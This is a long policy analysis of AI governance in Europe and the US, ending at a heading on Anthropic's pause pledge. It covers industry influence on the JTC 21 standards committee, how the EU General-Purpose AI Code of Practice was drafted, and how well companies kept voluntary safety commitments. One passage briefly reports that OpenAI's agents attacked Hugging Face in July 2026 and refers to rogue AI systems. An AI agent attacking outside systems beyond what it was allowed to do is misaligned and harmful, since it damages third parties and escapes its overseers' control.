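CEN and CENELEC do not publish who sits on JTC 21, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom other members described as involved. Including a few from conference pages and similar sources, it found 143 people.

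| Affiliation | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The first two rows give the widely reported figure of 55% for corporate members and consultants. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list. The investigation does not mention anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic, so its findings apply more to large technology companies in general than to the newer frontier developers.

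The list is incomplete. The Commission spoke of more than 200 experts, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives more than 300. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm everyone's claim to be a member. Consultants have more reason than civil servants to report their role online, because advertising their expertise on LinkedIn wins them clients. This is an obvious reason to expect a bias in who reported their role, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw none.

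The European Commission has given two different answers on whether industry holds the majority in JTC 21. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire from JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness.

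Both counts could be right if "independents" includes consultants. Only 54 of the 143 people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list worked directly for corporations, so by that definition the list would also be 62% non-corporate. The dispute would then be about who the consultants work for, and they do not have to name their clients. Outsiders cannot check the questionnaire results, which are on a platform that requires a personal login.

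CEN and CENELEC have not published their own count. In their statement to the Ombudsman, they discussed transparency. They cited the public enquiry, a committee website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said these efforts went beyond what was customary.

### What the committee has produced

Companies started with an advantage on the first important text, Europe's standard on quality management. Large technology companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, for this purpose. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also editing the European one. Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition of risk, a company could have weighed harm to someone's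 rights against its own profit.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year. The experts then agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where the law required. The Commission separately ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this purpose. The companies had set the starting text, as Wei and colleagues' interviews would suggest, but they did not get it adopted. The dissenting experts deserve some of the credit, as does the Commission, which could refuse to recognise the result. It is hard to know whether the experts would have prevailed without that threat.

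The replacement, EN 18286, is the first standard written for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it gained legal effect on 14 October 2026. Its drafting suggests that people without a vote can do a good deal in a working group. Small Business Standards, one of the four organisations with a right to take part, led the group responsible for the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer body ANEC and its experts contributed from the beginning.

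The other standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the two organisations adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed them up. Their new calendar set strict time limits on the phases in which experts deal with comments. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU has also postponed the duties, to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly so that standards can be ready. A long drafting process wears out a consumer group with two experts, but short deadlines may be worse for it, because a large company can put more people on a draft at once.

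### Money and openness

Together, the four organisations receive about €4.2 million a year from the EU. On average, Small Business Standards gets €1.65 million, ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. These grants cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission says the grants have grown since 2015 and offset most of the costs of taking part. ECOS nevertheless seems to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described gathering the unions' comments and attending the meetings as a full-time job.

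Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would shut out every company that provides AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. That is a fair objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but it does not apply to the milder request that consultants name their clients. The Commission also resisted opening the committee's papers. A 2024 court ruling had given the public access to finished standards that form part of EU law, but the Commission argued that the ruling does not cover agendas, minutes and experts' contributions, which are not part of the law. It added that it had to refuse access to these papers because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It also said that someone would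 have to assess how publishing the committee's membership would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model, which relies on selling standards.

The Ombudsman was not satisfied, noting in a letter of April 2026 that the public still could not see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She took the matter up with the Commission again on 27 November, though she can only recommend changes (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

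In October 2026 the European Commission proposed stronger duties on standards bodies to include civil society, academics and small firms, and free access to standards developed under EU law, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports. The Commission also wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. For sensitive products, the proposal would let the EU limit participation to organisations from Europe or like-minded countries, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026). That restriction is based on nationality, so it would not stop European companies from writing rules for themselves. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the proposal.

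### Three departures

A group without a vote can still walk out, and civil society groups have done so from three bodies that dealt with digital technology.

In 2014 an agency of the US Commerce Department convened companies and privacy groups to write a code of conduct for commercial facial recognition. Nine privacy and consumer organisations left together in June 2015. They said industry would not accept even the minimal principle that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name. A year later the remaining participants completed voluntary recommendations that did not make consent a condition for identifying a stranger.

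The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, resigned from the Global Network Initiative in October 2013. The initiative brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics to work on how companies should respond to government demands for data and censorship. Edward Snowden had just revealed the extent of American surveillance, and EFF said it could no longer put its name to joint statements when the government was preventing member companies from telling the other members what they had been made to do. In January 2014 the initiative reported that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo complied with its principles, but acknowledged that secrecy laws had kept the assessors from examining national security requests.

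Access Now, another digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically, and it thought the role of groups like itself was shrinking. In 2023, the partnership published guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large AI models.

EFF's case is the closest to Ayres and Braithwaite's argument, because EFF lacked the full information their scheme depends on, and the companies could not have supplied it. The privacy groups in the facial recognition talks understood the issue but could not stop a text they opposed. In Access Now's case, the members kept talking, but Access Now thought little came of it.

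None of the bodies stopped work when members left. The departures may have made the bodies' later texts less credible, which is a problem for companies that want to use the texts to reassure people, but the bodies also lost the members most likely to object to a weak clause.

### A study of 40 initiatives

Three departures might just be unlucky cases, so a broader study is useful. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) assessed 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments and involve several kinds of stakeholder in running them. The initiatives covered subjects from palm oil and mining to online privacy, and included the Global Network Initiative. The report was published by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of work at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic.

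The study examined the initiatives' influence, who took part, how strong and broad the standards were, how violations were detected, whether victims could obtain a remedy, and how the initiatives affected people's rights. It found that the initiatives had been influential and had made companies and civil society groups more used to dealing with each other. But although civil society groups were often present, few initiatives gave the people directly affected, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine, a place on the governing body. Many standards were narrow, monitoring was weak, and there was little evidence that the initiatives protected anyone's rights. MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives could be useful places for learning and building trust but should not replace regulation.

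This carries extra weight because MSI Integrity had spent a decade trying to make such initiatives work better. The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group, so it could not measure what companies would have done without the initiatives. Finding little evidence of benefit therefore doesn't show that there was none. The study also judged the initiatives as protectors of human rights, which is a demanding test for some of them. Dorothée Baumann-Pauly and colleagues had taken a more favourable view in 2017. After studying the Global Network Initiative and the Fair Labor Association, they argued that bodies which set human rights standards for a single industry are more likely to become legitimate than multi-stakeholder initiatives in general. An AI standards body would be a single-industry body of this kind.

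### Equal votes in forestry

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which was also among the 40, gives civil society an unusually strong say. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded it in 1993, a year after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit. The FSC sets standards for managing forests, and independent auditors certify the forests that meet them.

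FSC's members belong to an economic, social or environmental chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes regardless of its size, and its votes are split equally between members from richer countries and members from poorer ones. At first the economic side had only a quarter of the votes.

If every company voted the same way, the economic chamber would need a quarter of the other two chambers' votes to reach a simple majority. Under a two-thirds majority, which FSC has used for important decisions, it would need half of those votes, so companies could hardly pass a text alone. The higher threshold also protects companies, because the other two chambers together hold exactly two-thirds of the vote and could pass a rule against a united industry only if every one of their votes supported it.

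Under this system, if the 78 corporate members and consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list formed one chamber and the 13 people from civil society formed another, each civil society vote would count six times as much as a corporate one. Somebody would still have to decide which chamber the consultants belonged in.

The American timber industry's trade association set up a rival scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), in 1994. Companies wrote the early rules, and the association made participation a condition of membership. The two schemes make a fairly good natural comparison because they covered the same activity in the same country at the same time.

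FSC's standards were stricter. Constance McDermott, Emily Noah and Benjamin Cashore compared forest standards in *Differences That 'Matter'?* (2008) and found FSC's more prescriptive, meaning they more often required specific practices instead of a plan or a procedure. For example, SFI caps the average clear-cut at 120 acres, while FSC's American standards set regional limits that are generally lower. FSC also requires indigenous peoples' consent to forestry that affects their rights.

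SFI covers more forest in North America than FSC does, and PEFC, the international scheme that recognises SFI, covers more forest worldwide. Landowners had little reason to choose FSC's stricter label until buyers asked for it. In 1999 the retailer Home Depot promised to favour certified wood after activists campaigned outside its shops.

Each scheme also changed the other. Christine Overdevest, in *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010), found that SFI moved towards FSC's requirements under pressure from FSC and campaigners. SFI added outside audits and separated from the trade association in 2007, and its board now divides its seats equally among economic, social and environmental interests, much as FSC does. FSC changed less, but in *Governing Through Markets* (2004), Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom describe how it relaxed some of its rules to attract businesses, for instance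 by allowing its label on products that contained only a certain share of certified wood.

Equal votes may explain less of FSC's strictness than they seem to. Environmental groups helped to found it because they wanted strict rules, and they might have got them under another voting system. Strict wording also doesn't guarantee better forests. Allen Blackman and colleagues (2018) found no significant effect of FSC certification on deforestation in Mexico. Greenpeace International had supported FSC from the start and had a real say in it, but ended its membership in 2018 because it thought FSC was applying its standards unevenly.

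FSC had to balance strictness against uptake because landowners could choose SFI or no label at all. European AI companies will have less freedom once the high-risk duties apply, since a company that rejects the standard must still prove in some other way that it complies with the law. Civil society could therefore have a stronger vote in JTC 21 without driving companies away from the rules. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning looks more like the early SFI, an industry scheme with no legal duty behind it. SFI became stricter when it had a stricter competitor and customers who cared about the difference, but the planned authority has no such competitor so far.

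## The EU code of practice: independent drafters, companies consulted

Like the European standards, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is backed by a legal duty, but no committee had to agree on its wording. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text after listening to the companies and their critics, and they could keep a clause that most participants disliked. The process is therefore a fairly direct test of whether drafters can consult companies without letting them decide.

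### Article 56 and the choice of drafters

The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Most developers must document their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The most powerful models are classed as posing "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must also assess and reduce the risks, test and secure the models, and report serious incidents. Legislators added these duties late and left them vague. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that formal standards would have taken too long to supply the details, so legislators provided for a code of practice as well.

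Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, must encourage and facilitate such a code. The office may invite all developers of general-purpose models to help draw it up, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". The deadline was 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act came into force. If the code failed, the Commission could write common rules itself, which gave companies a reason to cooperate.

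The article does not specify who writes the text. The European AI Office set up four working groups and had their chairs and vice-chairs write it. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) lists expertise, ability to do the job and independence as the criteria for choosing them. They could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they were unpaid.

The 13 people it picked included former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, Stanford evaluation researcher Anka Reuel, and Yoshua Bengio. Most of them worked at institutions outside the EU. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three members of the Parliament had raised concerns about the timing and the group leaders' international expertise.

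### Who could talk to the drafters

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites applications and opens a public consultation |
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the first online plenary |
| 23 October 2024 | The chairs hold the first workshop for model developers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with 18 commitments |
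| 10 July 2025 | Final text, ten weeks late |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the member states' AI Board publish their finding that the code is adequate |

Anyone eligible could join the working groups and comment in writing. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counts 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. In it, the chairs wrote that earlier feedback had led to substantial changes.

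Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that the code is addressed mainly to developers, so they should be able to discuss it directly with the people writing it. The workshops took place under the Chatham House Rule, and the AI Office promised to give minutes to everyone in the plenary.

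In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, complained that this amounted to privileged access. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, relies on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers. The reported list of workshop invitees included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations were limited to the working groups and crowded online plenaries. Participants there submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Several sources said they never received the promised minutes. Civil society got one workshop, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

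Google had the opposite complaint. In January 2025 it told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did heavily outnumber developers, but asking a question in a plenary with hundreds of people gives a participant much less influence than spending an hour with the person writing the clause.

The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. Microsoft had contracted Wavestone to promote its AI assistant in French companies, Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several large developers, and the think tank CEPS took membership fees from Google, Meta and others. The consultants' work was partly logistical, but sources said they also reviewed or summarised written comments. This could matter because 13 unpaid people with other jobs may not read more than 300 submissions in full. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management,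 told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could compromise the contractors. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

The Commission did not reply to the campaigners before they published, and according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) they were still complaining in June that it had not responded. Its earlier explanation is a partial answer, because Article 56 does give developers a larger role than everybody else. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. None of this explains why participants did not get the minutes. The chairs said they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible,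 and one of them, Alexander Peukert, put a list of his meetings online. But all the chairs had to sign a confidentiality declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

Developers must assess their models for every systemic risk the code lists. According to DLA Piper (2024), the first draft listed cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

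Civil society groups wanted the discrimination entry to be broader, and CDT (2024) objected to the term "large-scale", among other things. The second draft introduced a weaker category of additional risks for developers to consider, and Google and Microsoft both argued in lobby papers that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move there from the mandatory list. They used identical wording, which Corporate Europe Observatory takes as proof that they coordinated, although both may have copied a trade association.

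The third draft changed the code so that developers would have to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this a narrow reading of the AI Act, whose recitals mention bias and discrimination as examples of the risks.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that other businesses build a vast range of products on a general-purpose model, often without its developer's direct knowledge, so those businesses should be responsible for uses that violate human rights. Civil society groups replied, in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), that the Act requires developers to assess all systemic risks, even if others must assess them too.

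The companies appear to have got what they asked for, but the lobby papers went to national governments, and nobody outside the process knows what reached the chairs or what they made of it. The drafters could have made the change because they found the argument about downstream businesses convincing or because they gave in to pressure. Political conditions had also changed. The Commission had promised to cut regulation, and in February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that European rules could kill the technology.

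The final text partly reversed this change. Its four default risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, but developers must also list other systemic risks that could stem from their model, and a risk to fundamental rights could qualify. Civil society had asked for a firm duty to check for particular harms. It got a general duty to look for harms, which leaves developers a good deal of discretion. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, told IAPP that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that developers had "obtained important concessions".

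The first draft listed the automation of AI research as a separate default risk. The final text does not, though loss of control may partly cover it. The removal drew hardly any public argument, and it is unclear who wanted it, or whether anyone did. The second draft also included key performance indicators, which would have given inspectors something definite to measure. The third draft replaced them with tighter reporting commitments, and it is again unclear who wanted the change. Companies had an obvious interest in it, but so did drafters trying to shorten an unwieldy text before a legal deadline.

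### External evaluation and copyright

Companies were less successful in resisting external evaluation. The third draft would have required developers of the riskiest models to obtain an outside assessment before release. A representative of a non-profit who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had pushed back on this. The final text still requires these developers to let external evaluators in, a provision that Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as controversial. Verdict refers to "potential" independent assessments, so a developer may be able to release some models without one.

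The same representative said that the resistance on external evaluation was nothing compared with the fight over copyright. The companies did better on copyright. The second draft would have required "copyright due diligence" on datasets that developers get from others. Google and Microsoft protested that this reversed the burden of proof. The third draft instead required "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the datasets, and it replaced a ban on infringing uses of the model with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final version is firmer in places. Developers must respect website owners' machine-readable refusals, avoid sites on an official list of infringers, prohibit infringing uses in their terms and set up a complaints procedure.

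On the provisions that outsiders can follow, the companies won a lasting change on discrimination and a partial one on copyright, but lost on external evaluation. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry participation shaped the code "to a significant extent". That seems fair, though the drafters clearly did not accept everything the companies asked for.

### The complaint that the code went beyond the law

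The companies accused the drafters of exceeding their powers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft argued that the requirements went beyond the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reports that the US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers, who does not share an AI company's interests, made a version of this argument in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). He wrote that a code may only clarify duties that already exist. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but it does not require outsiders to do this before release. Ebers argued that such a requirement should have come from elected legislators, and that the Commission cannot add to a law when it approves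 a code. He did not claim that external evaluation was a bad idea.

Ebers also criticised the process for lacking structured rules and for putting academics in charge, many of them without legal training or experience of writing standards. But he overstated the lack of political involvement when he said that the European Parliament had no input. The timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that the Parliament invited the chairs in December 2024 and that the chairs met the AI Board's subgroup in January.

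The substantive objection is harder to dismiss. One reply is that signing is voluntary, and a developer that finds external evaluation excessive can try to comply with the Act in another way. That reply is weaker if the AI Office treats the code as the normal way to comply and questions every alternative closely, because the extra requirement would then be close to compulsory.

Both complaints about the code can be right, because a text can require less than the Act does on discrimination and more than it does on external evaluation. Independent drafters don't necessarily stay closer to the law than companies would, and unlike legislators, they can't be voted out.

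### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which the Commission says reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign can expect more requests for information about how it complies.

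Meta rejected the code within eight days of its publication. During the drafting, it had threatened to do so unless the text changed significantly. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. The Commission accepted this, although Article 56 explicitly provides only for developers of less risky models to leave out the safety chapter. xAI's choice suggests that the clauses on dangerous capabilities, including those on external evaluators, were not why it declined to sign the whole code.

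The signatures are only modest evidence that companies accept rules they helped to shape. Meta and Apple could take part in the workshops, but neither has signed. Google signed despite complaining about the process. Companies probably signed more for legal convenience than out of a sense of ownership of the code.

### Since the Commission gained its powers

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It told signatories that, during that first year, the AI Office would assume good faith and help them comply if they did not carry out every commitment at once. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* points out that the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets fines.

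By September 2026 the signatories had set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. This gives the companies a regular way to discuss with the regulator what the text means in practice. Even if outside drafters chose the words, a phrase such as "reasonable efforts" means little until someone decides which efforts are enough. Civil society will find that discussion harder to follow than the drafting.

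OpenAI had signed the code before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the model behind most of the attack was used only internally. In its 2024 call, the AI Office noted that the Act's definition excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The third draft of the code, however, committed signatories to start assessing risks while a model was still in development. The AI Office will have to decide how far the duties apply to models that are still inside a laboratory, and Henna Virkkunen's claim in October that the Act can deal with rogue AI systems depends largely on that decision. The AI Office also had no enforcement powers until a few weeks after the attack.

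### How free the drafters were

Separating consultation from drafting affected at least one clause of the code, the one on external evaluation. European standards committees work by consensus, so companies that kept objecting to the clause might well have blocked it there. The code's chairs could include it without anyone's consent, and most of the large developers still signed the code.

However, the drafters needed companies to sign the code. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that it would be "a joke" if the companies stayed away, and expected the drafters to concede just enough to prevent that. Within about three weeks of publication, the large developers had signed the code and the Commission and the AI Board had approved it. This speed suggests that the drafters already had a good idea of what the companies would accept. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the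 EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati claimed in June 2025 that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

The AI Office could have avoided much of what the campaigners objected to by sending out the minutes, holding workshops for civil society from the first draft onwards and asking the chairs to publish a reason for each major change. The companies could still have explained technical problems, and outsiders could have judged whether the companies' arguments on discrimination deserved to succeed. As it is, outsiders cannot judge that properly before 2030, if at all.

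The AI Act probably did as much to protect the drafters' independence as the rules on who could be a chair. It had already fixed the basic duties, so the companies were bargaining over details and could not avoid those duties by leaving the talks. The Commission could also write its own rules if the process collapsed. This one case doesn't show how much of the result came from independent drafters and how much from that legal pressure. If 13 equally independent experts wrote a code for American developers, a company that disliked the clause on external evaluators could decline to sign and would have no federal duty to meet in some other way.

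## What a company's promise is worth

A developer that dislikes a voluntary text can refuse to sign it, as Meta did with the EU code, or sign it and then do very little. The value of a signature depends on whether it changes what the company does. People often discuss this as a question of credibility, but a promise may be credible either because the public trusts whoever made it or because there is good reason to expect the company to keep it. A promise can be credible in one sense and not the other, as when a popular company makes an empty promise or a widely disliked one makes a promise that it would be ruinous to break.

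### Whether the public trusts the author

Companies want the public's trust. The signatories of the White House accord wrote that its controls and audits would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Zuckerberg argued afterwards that it "should give people more confidence" in what each lab builds, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical and summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

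An August 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that does not campaign on AI, found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among AI experts, the figure was 55%. Pew asked about responsible development in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence of whether companies can police themselves, and they predate the incidents of 2026.

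In the same survey, 62% of adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. So people who distrust the companies don't necessarily trust the officials who would write the text instead. Excluding companies from the drafting would probably improve the text's reputation less than supporters of exclusion expect.

Distrust is also weak evidence of how companies behave, because hardly any of Pew's respondents could know whether a particular company tests its models properly. The wording of a promise and what happened to earlier promises are better evidence of whether it is likely to be kept.

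### Four tests

Suppose a company cares only about money. Keeping a promise costs it c. If it breaks the promise, outsiders find out with probability p, and the company then loses customers, staff or political goodwill worth L. It keeps the promise when c is smaller than p × L.

For example, suppose keeping the promise costs the company $50 million (c) and being caught breaking it costs $400 million (L). If outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of noticing a breach, the expected loss is $40 million, so the company does better to break the promise. If the chance is one in four, the expected loss is $100 million, and the same company, no more honest than before, does better to keep it.

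Four tests follow from this.

- **Specific.** The promise describes an action clearly enough that the company and its critics would agree on whether it had happened. Otherwise the company can always claim to have complied.
- **Checkable.** Somebody outside the company can get the evidence. A precise promise about a secret process still leaves p near zero.
- **Dated.** The company has to act by a certain day or when a certain event occurs. Without this, a company that has done nothing can say that it is still working on it.
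- **Costly to break.** Somebody will make the company pay for a breach, and the company can't escape by quietly rewriting the promise.

The tests are strict, because a promise can fail them and still be kept. Some people in companies keep promises because they made them, and sometimes the company was going to do what it promised anyway. In the second case the company has nothing to gain by breaking the promise, so the promise is reliable but adds nothing. A promise matters most when the company would gain a lot by breaking it, and that gain can grow after the company has signed.

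### The commitments of 2023

The best evidence on AI companies comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It examines the 2023 commitments, which Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024.

The White House had written eight commitments without stating what would count as fulfilling them, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They applied these to 16 companies, which required 480 judgements, and used only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

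The companies' average score on the 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had the least time, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got the credit automatically |
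| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described what its models can do, which also helps sales |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered a trust and safety team |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had a qualifying arrangement with the government |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find flaws) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every kind of risk listed |
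| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it was helping citizens to understand the technology |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The two averages for protecting the weights differ because Wang and colleagues give the data company Palantir zero in their text and full marks in their results table. By either average, protecting weights was the least documented of the eight promises.

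A company that kept a promise in secret scored zero. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promises. Wang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the companies made their promises publicly and say they support transparency. They concede that a company may have good reasons to hide its security arrangements, since a detailed description would help a thief. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each disclosed something about how they guard their model weights, so total silence isn't necessary.

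The scores therefore measure how much compliance an outsider could confirm. Actual compliance may be higher, especially on security. Other scoring choices raised the scores. Companies that generated no images still got credit for marking them. Companies also got credit for helpful steps even when their other actions contradicted those steps. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

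The vague wording let companies interpret their promises generously. Meta claimed that it had kept the promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. The White House hadn't specified how to interpret the promises, so both companies could choose a convenient reading without necessarily being dishonest.

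### Did companies keep what they helped to write?

At first sight, the 2023 commitments support the claim that companies are more likely to keep rules they helped write. The seven companies that joined in July had negotiated the text with the White House, and they averaged 69%. The eight that joined in September, when most of the text was already written, averaged 45%.

The July group also contained the richest developers. Six of its seven members later belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and those six had the highest scores, averaging 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average of the companies that joined later. It had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024. If helping to draft the commitments made companies keep them, Inflection should have scored higher, though one company in such trouble is a poor test.

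Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments, which would also explain why they were willing to sign first. Nobody recorded what the companies were doing in June 2023, so the study can't show how much of their later conduct the promises caused. A company that had always run security tests would get the same score as one that started because it signed.

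### Seoul and the published frameworks

The safety frameworks that 16 companies promised around the Seoul summit were easier to check. Each company had to state how it measures risks, what level of risk it would treat as intolerable, and what it would do if it could not keep a model below that level. The companies also accepted a deadline of the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

By December 2025 METR had counted 12 companies with such policies. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, joined the commitments later. The original signatories not on METR's list included Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu.

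By METR's count, roughly six in ten of the original signatories had done what they promised. The practical advantage of a dated promise to publish something is that anyone can see which companies broke it and embarrass them by name. But the count is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because each company chose its own limits. A company can keep its promise in full by publishing its framework on time with a threshold that no model is likely to reach.

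The Future of Life Institute tries to judge substance as well as disclosure in its AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the main developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and xAI each got a D. No company got better than a D on plans for preventing an existential catastrophe.

The institute also campaigns for tighter rules, so it gains when the grades look bad. Outside graders reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the institute still chooses them and decides what they assess. Meta could get a D in the index and 67% in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments because the index grades companies against the experts' idea of good practice, while the study grades them against their own promises. A company that promises little can therefore do well in the study.

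### Anthropic's pledge to pause

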